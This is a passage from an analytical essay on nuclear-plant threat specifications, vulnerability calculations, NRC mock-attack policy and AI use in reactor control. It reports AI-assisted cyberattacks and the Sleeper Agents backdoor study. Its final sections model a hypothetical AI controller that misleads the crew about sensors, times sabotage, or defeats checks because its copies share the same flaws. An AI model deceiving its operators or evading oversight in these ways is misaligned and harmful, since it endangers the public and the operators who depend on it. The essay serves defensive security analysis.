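| 4 | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| 5 | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

The tiers also differ in skill and in the equipment and access that attackers already have. RAND pairs each tier with a security level that should probably stop it. RAND thought no AI company could reach the fifth level without government help. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework uses these levels as reference points and recommends stronger security for more dangerous AI systems.

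Anthropic, another AI developer, has published something close to the upper limit of a DBT. When it introduced stricter security in May 2025, its policy covered criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and most employees. It excluded government programmes that target the company specifically, about ten non-state groups with similar resources, and insiders with sophisticated means or unusual access. The company had narrowed its coverage of insiders shortly before the stricter security took effect.

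Because Anthropic is open about its limit, attackers can tell roughly how strong they need to be, but outsiders can also argue about the limit, which they cannot do with the American DBT. Anthropic excluded government programmes for a different reason from the NRC's. It expected a stolen model to add little to what those attackers could already do. That argument does not apply to a reactor, where a successful saboteur does the same damage whatever else they can do.

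Another weakness of ranking attackers by resources is that a budget limits what they spend, but the damage depends on what the money buys. If tools improve, someone with $10,000 and a few weeks stays in the second tier but can do things that once required the third. The specification would then describe a larger set of attackers without any change to its wording.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010, sabotaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. It changed their speed while showing the staff recorded readings from normal operation. The control computers were not connected to the internet, and the program apparently reached them on removable drives. Outside analysts estimated that it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Most experts believe that the United States and Israel created it, though neither has officially acknowledged this.

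This attack was at the third level of the nuclear model and at least the fourth tier of RAND's. It used several flaws that the software's makers did not know about, and its designers understood the target in great detail. No power company could reasonably have specified it in advance. American operators would also not have to defeat an equivalent attack, since their rules exclude attacks by an enemy of the United States.

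The exclusion works less well for cyber attacks than for bombers. An air force can intercept a bomber before it reaches the plant, but once a malicious program is on a contractor's laptop, only the operator is left to stop it, and the operator's staff cannot tell whether a government or a criminal wrote it. The government can warn operators and threaten retaliation, but it is not at the plant to stop the program from spreading from the laptop to a pump. The operator can at least control the laptop. In 2012 the NRC objected to an industry document that could have been read as leaving digital test and maintenance equipment out of the cyber rule.

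A cyber weapon also survives its first use, unlike a missile, which is destroyed when it hits. Stuxnet spread to tens of thousands of computers in other countries, mostly without harming them, and programmers everywhere could take it apart and study how it worked. Attackers well below every operator's limit can therefore learn from a program that was above it.

### How fast AI moves the limit

AI systems have begun to do work that used to require teams of skilled people. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude system to attack about 30 organisations and broken into a few. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, although its results sometimes included passwords that did not work. People still chose the targets and approved the main steps.

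The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested seven AI models on a simulated company network that took 32 steps to compromise. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (March 2026) reports that, with the same amount of computing, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for a model released in August 2024 to 9.8 for one released in February 2026. Giving a model ten times as much computing improved its results by up to 59 percent and required no extra skill from the person running it.

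Weeks later, in April 2026, the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had decided not to release to the public, completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. Anthropic's own tests showed a larger difference. The company's previous model had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

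None of these tests involved a nuclear plant, and the institute's networks had no defenders watching for intruders. The March study also included a simulated industrial control system, where the newest models completed only one or two of seven steps on average. That result is a poor guide to what attackers can do at the end of the year, because developers have since released much stronger models.

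The knowledge-based model helps separate what AI changes from what it does not. AI readily supplies the first level of knowledge and can teach much of the second. It can also explain in general how reactors work, which weakens part of the barrier at the third level. It does not automatically have a particular plant's settings, and it cannot send a command to a computer with no outside connection. The auditors describe American plants' critical systems as isolated from external networks, including the internet. Those limits on access depend much less on the attacker's skill, if the isolation is real and nobody carries an infected laptop past it. They would not apply to an AI system that the operator had installed in the controls.

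Defenders also use AI. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to software companies and other organisations so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers found them. A browser company can send its users a patch within days, but a nuclear operator must evaluate any change to a protected system before making it. Meanwhile, attackers can study the published patch to identify the flaw, then exploit it at plants that have not yet installed the patch.

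Regulation changes much more slowly than the technology. The NRC issued Regulatory Guide 5.71 in January 2010, according to a timeline by Drake (2026), an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories. Gavrilas's *Response to SRM-CTH210414-NSIR, Issuance of Regulatory Guide 5.71, Revision 1* dates the first revision to February 2023. From 2026, inspectors examine each plant's cyber security every three years instead of every two, cutting inspections from 27 a year to 19. Each team also has one outside specialist instead of two. The NRC can revise its confidential documents more quickly, but even its annual threat review would have missed the change between February and April 2026.

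### The 2026 proposals and the missing notifications

In June 2026, the NRC proposed removing about 19 percent of the controls in its guide, or about 28 controls if the percentage refers to the full list of 147. The agency wants to concentrate on safety and security and drop what it calls "general cybersecurity hygiene". Operators could also get credit for good practices they already follow that are not in the guide. The draft was among thirteen guides the agency released on 23 June, listed in NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guides* (2026).

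The cut would have little immediate effect, because nearly every plant follows the industry's template. It matters more for new plants, and as a precedent if the industry asks to shorten its own list. Whether it weakens security depends on which controls are removed. Some probably require a lot of paperwork without stopping any attackers. But basic hygiene, such as closing unused accounts, removes weaknesses that intruders can easily exploit, and AI makes such weaknesses easier to search for.

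New plants under the older licensing rules could choose between the 2009 cyber rule and the newer consequence-based one. The proposal would also let people view confidential Safeguards Information on networked computers with approved security controls, whereas they must now use computers with no network connection. One of the NRC's reasons is that the DBT focuses on non-state attackers. That focus makes sense for deciding whom a guard force must fight, but it is a weak reason to relax protection of documents, because foreign intelligence services are among those most likely to steal them.

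The NRC would also abolish the separate notices that operators must send it about cyber events. In more than ten years, no operator has sent one. According to the NRC's *Cybersecurity Event Notifications* (2023), the notices were meant to reveal early signs of larger attacks, and patterns across plants that no single operator could see. Operators have one, four or eight hours to send a notice, depending on the event. The NRC encourages them to report suspicions quickly and withdraw the report if they were wrong.

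It would be easy to conclude that nobody has attacked an American plant's protected computers since 2015. But the expected number of notices is

N × d × r,

where N is the number of attacks that qualify, d is the chance that the operator recognises one, and r is the chance that it then reports the attack under this particular rule. If any of the three is zero, no notices arrive. The NRC's own explanation is that operators used the general reporting rules for safety and security events instead, which means that r was close to zero. There could have been 40 qualifying attacks, and the count would have been the same.

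The lack of reports is therefore good evidence that the rule duplicated others, but it tells us almost nothing about attackers. The NRC's guide suggests that some events did occur, since the agency based many of its examples on actual cyber events at regulated facilities or on operators' questions about particular cases. A count of cyber events reported under the general rules would be more informative, but the proposal does not give one. That count would still miss every attack that operators mistook for an ordinary breakdown, and the most capable attackers would try to make their attacks look like breakdowns.

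Abolishing a notice that nobody sends does little harm, and a single reporting system is easier to use. But under the proposal, operators would choose a reporting rule according to the function that the event affected, so an operator that found an intruder's program before it had affected anything might have no obvious rule to use. Such a discovery could be the earliest warning that other plants would get.

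## Checking the protection by calculation and by mock attack

Attacks on nuclear plants are so rare that a regulator can't judge a plant's protection by its record. Instead, evaluators do a vulnerability assessment, in which they take an attacker from the DBT, calculate how an attack would go, and at some sites act it out with guards and a mock adversary team. The IAEA's draft guide *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems at Nuclear Facilities* (2022) describes performance-based evaluation as determining whether a plant's design is effective against the capabilities in the government's threat statement. The same plant could therefore pass against one specified attacker and fail against another.

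A British guide, *Vulnerability Assessments* by the National Nuclear Laboratory and Global Nuclear Security Partners, recommends tracing the routes to each target, working out attack scenarios, and checking the results for high-consequence sites by a further method, such as a wargame or a mock attack. It also recommends an independent team and a reviewer who took no part in the work, because people who depend on a good result may overlook weaknesses.

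### Targets, paths and times

Reactors have backups, so attackers seldom achieve much by wrecking a single pump. They have to disable a target set, which NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* defines as the minimum combination of equipment or crew actions whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or uncover the spent fuel. Suppose either of two pumps can cool a reactor, and each pump has its own power cable. The attackers must disable each pump or its cable, which gives four target sets: both pumps, both cables, or either pump with the other pump's cable. The guards only have to keep one pump and its cable working. Target sets include crew actions because opening a valve by hand may be as useful as running a pump, and attackers could stop a technician from reaching the valve.

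An adversary path is a route from outside the site to the target, including every fence, door and stretch of open ground along it. The task time is how long the attackers need to finish from a given point on the path. The response time is the time from the first alarm until enough guards are in position to stop the attackers. It includes the time needed to check the alarm on camera, call the guards by radio, put on equipment and run into position.

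Evaluators should measure guards' response times in drills and avoid relying on the fastest. In *Assessment of Physical Security Modeling and Simulation in the Vulnerability Assessment Process*, Byrum, Pickrell and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with five invented drills in which guards took 123 to 142 seconds, and they use the 75th percentile, 140 seconds. They also tell analysts to count only the guards that a site must have on duty, because extra guards may be absent on the day of an attack.

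### The calculation

A plant stops an armed attack if its guards reach the attackers in time and then win the fight. System effectiveness, P_E, is the probability of both:

P_E = P_I × P_N.

P_I is the probability of interruption, the chance that the plant detects the attackers early enough for guards to confront them before they finish. P_N is the probability of neutralisation, the chance that the guards then stop them.

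P_I is easy to calculate if all the times are fixed. Let T be the response time, rᵢ the task time that remains when the attackers pass detection point i, and P_D,i the chance of detecting them there. An alarm is useful only if it leaves more task time than the guards need. The attackers avoid interruption only by passing every useful point undetected, so if the detection points work independently,

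P_I = 1 − Π (1 − P_D,i), multiplying over the points where rᵢ > T.

The last useful point on the path is the critical detection point. Better alarms beyond it do not increase P_I.

Each P_D is also the product of the probabilities that the sensor reacts, that its signal reaches the alarm station, and that the person there recognises an attack. If these are 95, 99 and 96 percent, P_D is about 90 percent.

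The method is old and needs little computing power. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977) describes a version that runs on a programmable pocket calculator and evaluates a security system "under specified conditions of threat".

### A worked example

Suppose that Kestria's guards need 300 seconds to respond. The armed group in the DBT first crosses a fence, where the plant has a 0.5 chance of detecting it and it still needs 450 seconds. It then breaks through a door, where the chance is 0.9 and 330 seconds remain. Both alarms leave more than 300 seconds, so both count:

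P_I = 1 − (1 − 0.5)(1 − 0.9) = 0.95.

If the guards win nine fights in ten, P_E is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86.

Now suppose the group brings 25 kilograms of explosive instead of the 20 in the DBT. It uses the extra five to blast through an inner gate instead of cutting it, which saves 90 seconds after the group passes the door. The door alarm now leaves only 240 seconds, so guards who respond to it arrive a minute late. The fence alarm leaves 360 seconds, so guards who respond to it still arrive in time. P_I falls to 0.5 and P_E to 0.45, although the plant is the same and the attackers are only slightly better equipped.

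| Time saved after the door | Useful alarms | P_I | P_E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 30 seconds | Fence and door | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| 30 to 149 seconds | Fence | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 150 seconds or more | None | 0 | 0 |

The NRC expects a "graded reduction in effectiveness" against a stronger force. That may describe P_N fairly well, because a few extra attackers make a fight somewhat harder to win, but P_I can drop suddenly when an alarm becomes too late to be useful. A manager who knows only that P_E is 0.86 cannot tell that attackers 30 seconds faster would cut it almost in half.

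An evaluator who considers only the specified attacker may also reject a worthwhile improvement. Raising the fence's detection probability from 0.5 to 0.9 would increase P_I against the faster group from 0.5 to 0.9. Against the specified group, it would increase P_I only from 0.95 to 0.99, which might look like a waste of money.

### When the times vary

Guards' and attackers' times vary, which turns the sudden drops into slopes and often lowers the original result. In Sandia National Laboratories' training exercise *Path Analysis* (2011), the guards need 146 seconds on average, and the first alarm that is likely to work leaves them 164 seconds. With fixed times, P_I would be about 0.78. But the guards' time has a standard deviation of 44 seconds and the margin is only 18 seconds, so they would often be too late, and the exercise's spreadsheet gives a P_I of 0.54.

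The students then try some improvements. If the guards need only 90 seconds, P_I rises to 0.88, and two more minutes of delay at the target raise it to 0.99. Then adding a vibration sensor to the inner fence does not change the rounded result.

The same correction applies in Kestria. If the guards' margin has a standard deviation of 40 seconds, P_I is about 0.85 against the specified group and 0.50 against the faster one. The drop is smaller than before only because the fixed times made the original figure too optimistic. The critical detection point can also move from one simulated attack to the next. According to *Stochastic multi path vulnerability assessment*, allowing for this movement gives a wider range of P_I values than treating the point as fixed.

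### What the calculation can miss

The formula applies to one path, but attackers can choose among many, so a plant's effectiveness against an attacker is the lowest P_E on any path available to that attacker. Software can search for the weakest path, but only among those entered into it. Byrum and colleagues warn that no program can find a route through an underground passage missing from its data. They also tell analysts to include routes through areas of high radiation, since the attackers in the DBT do not care about harm unless it will stop them immediately.

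Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the alarms fail independently. If there is a one in five chance that a hacker or an insider silences both of Kestria's alarms, P_I falls from 0.95 to 0.76, and better sensors would not prevent the drop.

P_N is harder to estimate than P_I. American government nuclear sites first used a simple mathematical model of the fight, but most found it too inaccurate. From about 1992 they used military simulations in which people controlled the fighters on each side, so a ten-minute fight took at least ten minutes to run. After September 2001 the DBTs became too demanding for this to be practical. Newer programs can run hundreds of simulated attacks without human players, but they cannot predict the outcome of a single attack, and no method models morale or tactical decisions well.

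The attackers' attributes can affect P_E as much as anything the operator controls. Byrum and colleagues demonstrate this with made-up data for an imaginary plant. The two factors with the largest effect on P_E were the weight of the attackers' explosives and the guards' chance of hitting and killing their opponents. Which of the two ranked first depended on the statistical method. The amount of explosive is one of the secret numbers in the American DBTs.

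Analysts can also state how sure they are of P_E. In another example with invented data, there is a 50 percent chance that the true value is at least 0.89 and a 95 percent chance that it is at least 0.75. Reporting these probabilities is more honest than giving a single figure, but they reflect only the uncertainty in the data on one scenario, not the chance that the real attackers are stronger than those in the DBT.

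### How a mock attack works

A simulation contains only the behaviour someone has programmed into it, so Byrum and colleagues regard tests with real people as irreplaceable. Such tests can reveal poor training or fatigue. After watching mock attacks, for example, NRC inspectors have advised operators on how guards should move and identify targets to avoid shooting each other.

NRC inspectors conduct these force-on-force exercises at each power plant every three years. They tour the site, study the guards' plan and try out attacks on a model of the plant. They then look for weaknesses in the plan and choose the scenarios, with help from active-duty members of the military's Special Operations Command. The mock adversary team spends the next two weeks preparing and rehearsing, and during this time the operator may object that a scenario is unrealistic or exceeds the DBT.

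The mock attack takes place the following week. Both sides use laser equipment and weapons that fire blanks, while a separate shift of guards protects the plant from real attackers. The mock team tries to reach the equipment in a target set and simulate destroying it. The team doesn't blow up real doors, so someone has to estimate beforehand how long each breach would take. If that estimate is wrong, the exercise will contain the same error as the calculation.

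The industry provides the mock attackers. The Nuclear Energy Institute, its trade association, manages one team, and the power companies Entergy and NextEra manage another. NRC inspectors and Special Operations advisers supervise both teams.

An exercise counts as "ineffective", essentially a failure, if the attackers destroy every item in the selected target set. It is "marginal" if they destroy only some of the items before the guards stop them, and "indeterminate" if a serious problem with the exercise makes the outcome unclear. Otherwise it is "effective".

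### The record since 1991

The NRC has run mock attacks at power plants since 1991. *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) reports that by 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and 27 of those tested (47 percent) had failed to stop the mock attackers from causing a simulated meltdown. They failed even though the owners knew the tests were coming and had strengthened their security beforehand. If the mock teams followed the DBT, and outside experts were right that it specified three attackers and a passive insider, nearly half the tested plants failed against a very small force.

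The plants were supposed to defeat the attackers in the DBT, and many evidently could not. But real attackers might have been less skilled than the NRC's teams, which had help from special forces veterans, so a real attack would not necessarily have succeeded 47 percent of the time.

In the summer of 1998 the NRC ended the programme under pressure from the industry. David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who led the tests, filed a formal dissent, and the NRC restored the programme after the dispute reached the press. The industry then proposed that operators test themselves while the NRC watched. Orrik called this a "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford". Lyman writes that the NRC was about to adopt the idea when the attacks of September 2001 made it politically unpopular.

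The NRC suspended the exercises while it reviewed its security programme and began a redesigned version in November 2004. In 2005 Congress required testing at least every three years. The NRC later reduced the number of exercises it ran at each plant in a three-year cycle, from three to two in 2014 and from two to one in January 2026.

Lyman reports that plants now do much better, although about 5 to 10 percent of them still fail each year. The NRC's figures are broadly consistent with this. In 2025 the agency completed 33 exercises at 18 sites, including one fuel plant, and rated 30 effective, one marginal and two ineffective. In 2023 it completed 35 and rated 33 effective, one indeterminate and one ineffective. From 2018 to 2025 it rated eight exercises ineffective, never more than two in a year. If the NRC tested 18 sites every year and none failed twice in one visit, about 6 percent of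 tested sites failed each year. The rate per exercise is about half that, because most sites had two exercises.

The improvement since 1998 is probably real, especially because the specified attackers have become stronger. But part of it could come from easier tests, because the NRC provided the early mock attack teams and the industry manages the present ones. Outsiders cannot separate the two effects without seeing the scenarios.

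Plants that failed these exercises have faced mild regulatory consequences. All eight ineffective exercises led to "Green" findings, the lowest of four grades, which the NRC uses for problems of very low security significance. Operators had to correct the weaknesses, and the NRC expects them to add temporary protection where necessary until they do. The grade still seems odd for an exercise in which the mock attackers destroyed everything they needed to cause a meltdown.

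### The decision to let operators run the tests

In 2025 the Nuclear Energy Institute asked the NRC to stop leading the exercises. In *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (February 2026), the agency's staff instead proposed returning to two NRC-run exercises in the same visit, because a single exercise may end quickly or test only one line of attack. The NRC would select the target sets, the direction of attack and the attackers' capabilities. Operators could then choose to write the detailed scenario, subject to the NRC's approval.

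The commissioners went further in April, when NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) directed the agency to stop conducting mock attacks after the current cycle ends in 2028 and to observe a single operator-run exercise instead. Until then, the NRC will run one exercise at each plant and inspect one operator-run exercise. The staff must present a plan for the change by June 2028.

The NRC's main reason is efficiency. According to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026), the revised security inspections will use about half as many resources as before. The staff estimated that force-on-force testing would take 48 to 69 inspector hours a year at each plant instead of 131, even with the two exercises they wanted.

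NRC official Jeremy Groom gave Nuclear News two further reasons. Operators know their plants better than the NRC does, so their involvement should make the scenarios more realistic. The NRC will also stop rating exercises as effective or ineffective, since the ratings, he thinks, made both sides concentrate on winning rather than learning. The staff had argued too that interruptions and simulated explosions can distort a result, and that the ratings led to disputes over scenarios. These concerns are reasonable. A security manager who expects a bad rating has a motive to argue with the inspectors about the scenario and may learn less from losing.

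Lyman calls the new arrangement "a stage-managed event" in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), and compares it to professional wrestling. He believes that letting plant managers run their own tests creates a conflict of interest that violates the 2005 law. The law requires the NRC to "conduct security evaluations" that include force-on-force exercises, and to mitigate conflicts of interest that could influence the results. The NRC could argue that observing and judging an exercise run by someone else still counts as conducting an evaluation, but the conflict-of-interest requirement is harder to satisfy.

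The existing programme was not fully independent, because the industry already managed the mock attackers. But the NRC staff listed three safeguards against conflicts of interest: an independent mock adversary team, standard laser equipment and scenarios written by the NRC. They acknowledged that none of these applies to the operator-run exercises that the NRC now observes. The commissioners' decision mentions moving away from NRC-provided teams and equipment, so the 2028 plan will need other safeguards.

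Groom's point about knowledge is also an argument against the change. The operator's staff probably know which door is weakest, but the operator has a reason not to test it, because it would have to pay to strengthen the door if a mock attack succeeded there. The proposal was modelled partly on emergency drills, for which operators already write the scenarios. That works better for drills, because a fire doesn't target a plant's weak points as an attacker would.

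Ending the ratings will also make a decline harder to notice. Inspectors will still record individual weaknesses, and operators must correct them. But the NRC staff expect to change the annual report to Congress because there will be no formal outcomes to put in it, and outsiders will lose the series that shows eight ineffective exercises in eight years. The commissioners told the staff to adjust oversight promptly if performance gets significantly worse, and to do that the NRC will need another measure it can compare from year to year.

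### Which attackers the exercises include

The staff also plan to limit how many of the DBT's attributes a single scenario can combine. An industry-written scoring system, based on one the Department of Energy uses, would give each scenario a score and set a maximum. The staff want scenarios to be challenging but "reasonable for a private security force to defend against". This applies something like the private-guard-force test a second time, to decide which of the DBT's attackers the guards face in an exercise.

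Some limit is defensible, since the IAEA also advises against combining the most extreme traits of different groups. The staff concede that people may think the exercises do not test the full DBT, and for some combinations they would be right. In Kestria, guards might defeat a team that arrives by river in one exercise and survive a truck bomb at the gate in the next, but still lose if both happened at once.

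Mock attack teams would also stop using some tactics that are hard to simulate fairly. The staff's example is entry through unattended openings, which are narrow passages that cross a security boundary. Inspectors would look for weaknesses there by other means. This may avoid unrealistic exercises, but a real attacker might choose such an opening because guards seldom practise defending it.

### What a pass shows

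Passing one exercise is weak evidence of adequate protection, even against attackers inside the DBT. Suppose one plant has a P_E of 0.86 and another has 0.45. The weaker plant would pass a single exercise 45 percent of the time and two independent exercises about 20 percent of the time. The stronger plant would pass both about 74 percent of the time, so it would fail at least one about a quarter of the time. A second exercise makes it noticeably easier to tell the plants apart, which is another argument for the staff's proposal. Results from many plants are better evidence about the industry, but they cannot show which plant is weak.

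A pass is also some evidence that the guards can defeat weaker attackers of the same kind. If they defeat ten people with rifles, they can probably defeat six who use the same route, tools and tactics. A pass is very little evidence that they can defeat twelve attackers, or ten who are 30 seconds faster. Because the mock team stays within the DBT, the exercise cannot show how far beyond that limit the plant's protection would hold.

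Byrum and colleagues point out that operators can simulate attackers stronger than the DBT without the safety restrictions of a live exercise. Kestria's operator could repeat its calculation with attackers who are ten, twenty and thirty seconds faster to find the point at which the door alarm becomes useless. It could then add more delay, or at least tell the authority how small the margin is.

This works only if the attacker differs from the specification in a quantity the model already contains, such as speed, numbers or explosives. If an insider is already beside the pump, the evaluator would have to estimate the chance that somebody recognises the insider's work as sabotage, and a faster guard force would not change that chance.

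## Applying the method to an AI system inside the plant's control

The attackers in a DBT are people, but an operator can now give access to software that reads the plant's records, makes plans and, if connected to equipment, adjusts it. Nobody has reported an AI system turning against a nuclear plant, so a hostile one is hypothetical. But a DBT can include capabilities that no attacker has yet demonstrated, and most American plants have begun to use AI.

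### What AI does in nuclear plants today

The most widely offered AI tools in American plants search documents. In August 2026 Atomic Canyon, a Californian company, launched the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), developed with three industry organisations. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* describes one tool that answers plain-language questions from regulatory guides and technical reports, and another that finds past events at other plants that resemble a current problem. By October operators had been offered AI tools for nearly all 94 American reactors and had accepted them for most, according to an IEEE Spectrum article excerpted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026).

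These tools are moving closer to the equipment. Atomic Canyon planned to start testing a troubleshooting assistant before the end of 2026. Another of its products connects AI to a plant's procedures, maintenance history and engineering records. The Diablo Canyon plant in California received an early version in 2024.

Other AI systems monitor the plant's instruments. Plants use machine learning to decide when equipment needs maintenance. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) traces this practice to experiments in the 1990s at the Halden Project, a research programme in Norway. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* describes an exercise in which regulators from several countries practised assessing a system that looks for anomalies in live plant data.

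The nearest thing to AI control of a reactor took place at Purdue University in Indiana. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes how a team in Idaho moved a control rod in Purdue's small research reactor to keep its power steady. The team first used an ordinary automatic control loop, then added a model trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error). Nobody at the reactor moved the rod by hand. The reactor's own safety systems kept full control and could have overridden the model at any time.

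Several developers want to go further with new reactors. *Human Factors Considerations for Anticipated Uses of Autonomy in Advanced Reactor Technologies*, a review written to help the NRC update its guidance, covers concepts up to fully autonomous operation. Westinghouse advertises that its eVinci microreactor can run autonomously on a conventional logic platform, so autonomy does not require AI. The University of Michigan has studied a reinforcement-learning controller for another microreactor, according to James (2025) in *Machine Learning Could Enable Automated Microreactor Control*. The most ambitious plan comes from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which in July 2026 presented a five-layer AI system to manage reactors from design to decommissioning, according to Zaremba (2026) in *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?*.

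### Narrow controllers and general-purpose models

The Purdue model and a chatbot are both called AI, but they pose very different security problems. A narrow controller takes a fixed set of measurements and returns a number, such as a rod position. Bye argues that engineers can treat such a program much like ordinary software, because they can check to some extent that it gives the same output for the same input. It could still fail dangerously, and an intruder could tamper with it, but it has no information about guards or passwords and cannot write a program or a persuasive message. The existing cyber rules suit it fairly well because they treat it as a device that the operator must protect.

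A general-purpose model has all its abilities available in every job. An operator may want help only with feedwater, but the same model can also write code, explain how to defeat an alarm and draft a convincing work order. Bye also points out that large language models invent answers. Their developers may be pleased with 94 percent accuracy, but a 6 percent error rate is 60,000 times the failure rate of around one in a million that nuclear control needs.

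None of the examples above puts a general-purpose model in direct control of a power reactor. Bye discusses using one to filter alarms or help the crew work out what has gone wrong, which would put it inside the control loop even though a person still operated the controls. He also warns that an office tool can end up in this role. For example, a program that searches old event reports raises few concerns until somebody uses it to advise the control room during an event.

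### What regulators allow

The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, issued in 2023, distinguishes automation, in which a system follows rules written in advance, from autonomy, in which training on data determines what the system does and when. It sets out five levels of autonomy. The examples here are illustrative and do not come from the agency.

| Level | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
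| 0 | No AI | A conventional automatic shutdown |
| 1: insight | People, with advice that does not affect safety, security or control | Searching old event reports |
| 2: collaboration | People, who check and carry out recommendations that could affect them | Suggesting the cause of an alarm |
| 3: operation | The system, supervised by people | Setting a power target while the crew watch |
| 4: fully autonomous | The system alone | Running an unstaffed microreactor |

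*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) sets out principles shared by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators. It considers how autonomous an AI system is together with how serious its failure would be. The most demanding case is a system whose failure would matter and whose output nobody has time to check. In that case, either the AI must work properly or sturdier equipment must contain its mistakes.

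The three regulators acknowledge that it is difficult to prove an AI component will work properly. They know of no method for calculating the probability that one fails. They think testing alone cannot give significant assurance, because most AI systems have far too many internal states to test. They write that for some uses, the consequences of failure may be so severe that an operator would struggle to justify AI at all. These principles are not binding.

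No US rule specific to AI stops an operator from proposing it for reactor control. The NRC reviewed its regulations and more than 500 guides in 2024 and judged the framework generally sufficient. The review flagged 71 guides with possible gaps (Dennis, 2025, *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*). Some guides assume that a person carries out an action, and some test programmes for new plants might leave out the AI. According to Nuclear Engineering International, if nobody worked in the control room, rules about breathable air there might have to protect the equipment instead. The NRC working group that studied the gaps preferred new guidance documents and considered new regulations among the least desirable options, along with changing nothing.

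Meanwhile, the rules for new reactors have loosened. Part 53, which the NRC completed in 2026, allows a plant to change its output automatically in response to outside signals, with suitable safeguards. *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), a commentary by the law firm K&L Gates, notes that older rules do not permit this, and that Part 53 also lets operators base the number of licensed staff on an analysis of their own plant. The NRC is preparing a companion rule for microreactors, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*.

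Research in this area still lags. The NRC's *Research Information Letters* (2026) lists one letter on remote operation, from April, and one on autonomous operation, from May. OrangeSlices AI's *NRC Targets AI and Nuclear Cybersecurity in New Small Business Solicitation* reports that the agency has also sought contractors to study the cyber security of AI inside reactors. The terms on the NRC's newest pages may mislead readers. Since an executive order of September 2026, the agency has been replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and its *Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that both terms mean the same technology.

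All this work treats AI as a component that may fail or that an attacker may corrupt. The three regulators mention, for example, that someone could alter a system's behaviour through its training data. A DBT describes an attacker's aims, skills and accomplices, and nobody has yet had to describe a component in those terms.

### An AI system for Kestria

Suppose Kestria's operator installs a general-purpose model on its own computers to match the plant's output more closely to demand. Once a minute, the system reads 400 measurements and sends two targets to the plant's conventional controllers, one for reactor power and one for feedwater, the water that the reactor's heat turns into steam. It also shows the crew a sentence explaining each change. It has no connection to the reactor trip, the separate equipment that shuts the reactor down when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. The crew supervise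 the system, so it is at the NRC's level 3.

Kestria's authority must first decide whether the system belongs in the DBT. The system has no known motive, but the authority cannot exclude it for that reason, because there is hardly any evidence about its aims. Excluding it because it is not connected to the trip, and so could not cause a release, would repeat the mistake of leaving out a gang because a fence would stop it. The operator could connect the system to the trip next year and justify this by pointing out that the DBT lists no such threat. If the authority wants to rely on the separation, it has to require that the system stay separate from the trip.

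The authority decides to fill in the form.

| Attribute | Entry | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 400 measurements | Inspectors can check the wiring and permissions |
| Actuators | Two targets, once a minute | Inspectors can check the wiring |
| Messages | One sentence a minute, to the crew | Inspectors can check the software, but not how the crew will react |
| Knowledge | Whatever was in its training data, and whatever it can infer from the measurements | Nobody can list it |
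| Skill | Unknown | Tests show a minimum |
| Planning | Unknown | Tests show a minimum |
| Number | One installed copy, with others in use elsewhere | The operator can count its own copies |
| Collusion | Unknown | No accepted method |
| Timing | Any minute during years of service | None needed, since nothing limits it |
| Aim | Unknown | Early research only |

The entries on information and actuators are better than any in the armed group's column. The operator can make "two targets, once a minute" true through cabling and software, rather than estimating it from intelligence reports, and two evaluators would read it the same way.

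The entry on messages is less useful, though it looks just as precise. The system could tell the crew that a sensor has failed and should be ignored. A technician who acted on that would be an unwitting insider in the IAEA's sense, with access the system lacks. How much the system could achieve this way depends on how persuasive it is, so any limit on its access partly depends on a limit on its skill.

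The system's knowledge of the plant is also hard to limit. Outside attackers have difficulty learning a particular plant's temperatures, pressures and control logic, but the operator would give this system much of that information every minute, because the system needs it to do its job.

The entry for planning affects the whole defence. A system that considered only the next minute might make a mistake large enough for someone to see, while one that could plan for months might keep every target within its normal range and wait to act until a backup pump was out for repair.

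Timing causes a similar problem. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told that it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour. The researchers planted it deliberately, so the experiment does not show that models develop such habits by themselves, but it does show that a clean record before a certain date can fail to predict a model's behaviour afterwards.

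### Copies are not independent

Counting attackers is of little use when an operator can start a second copy of a model in minutes. If Kestria's operator used the same model to set targets, filter alarms and draft maintenance instructions, the authority could count three systems or one. Counting one is more accurate when judging whether any of them could be relied on to stop a malicious one, because all three run the same model.

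Copies also undermine the two-person rule. Let q be the chance that a model has some dangerous flaw, and c the chance that the model checking it shares the flaw, given that the first one has it. Then

P(both have the flaw) = q × c.

For two independent workers, c equals q, which gave the earlier figure of one in a million. For two copies of one model, c is 1 because they are the same file. If q is one in 1,000, the result stays at one in 1,000 no matter how many copies check each other or how the pairs are rotated.

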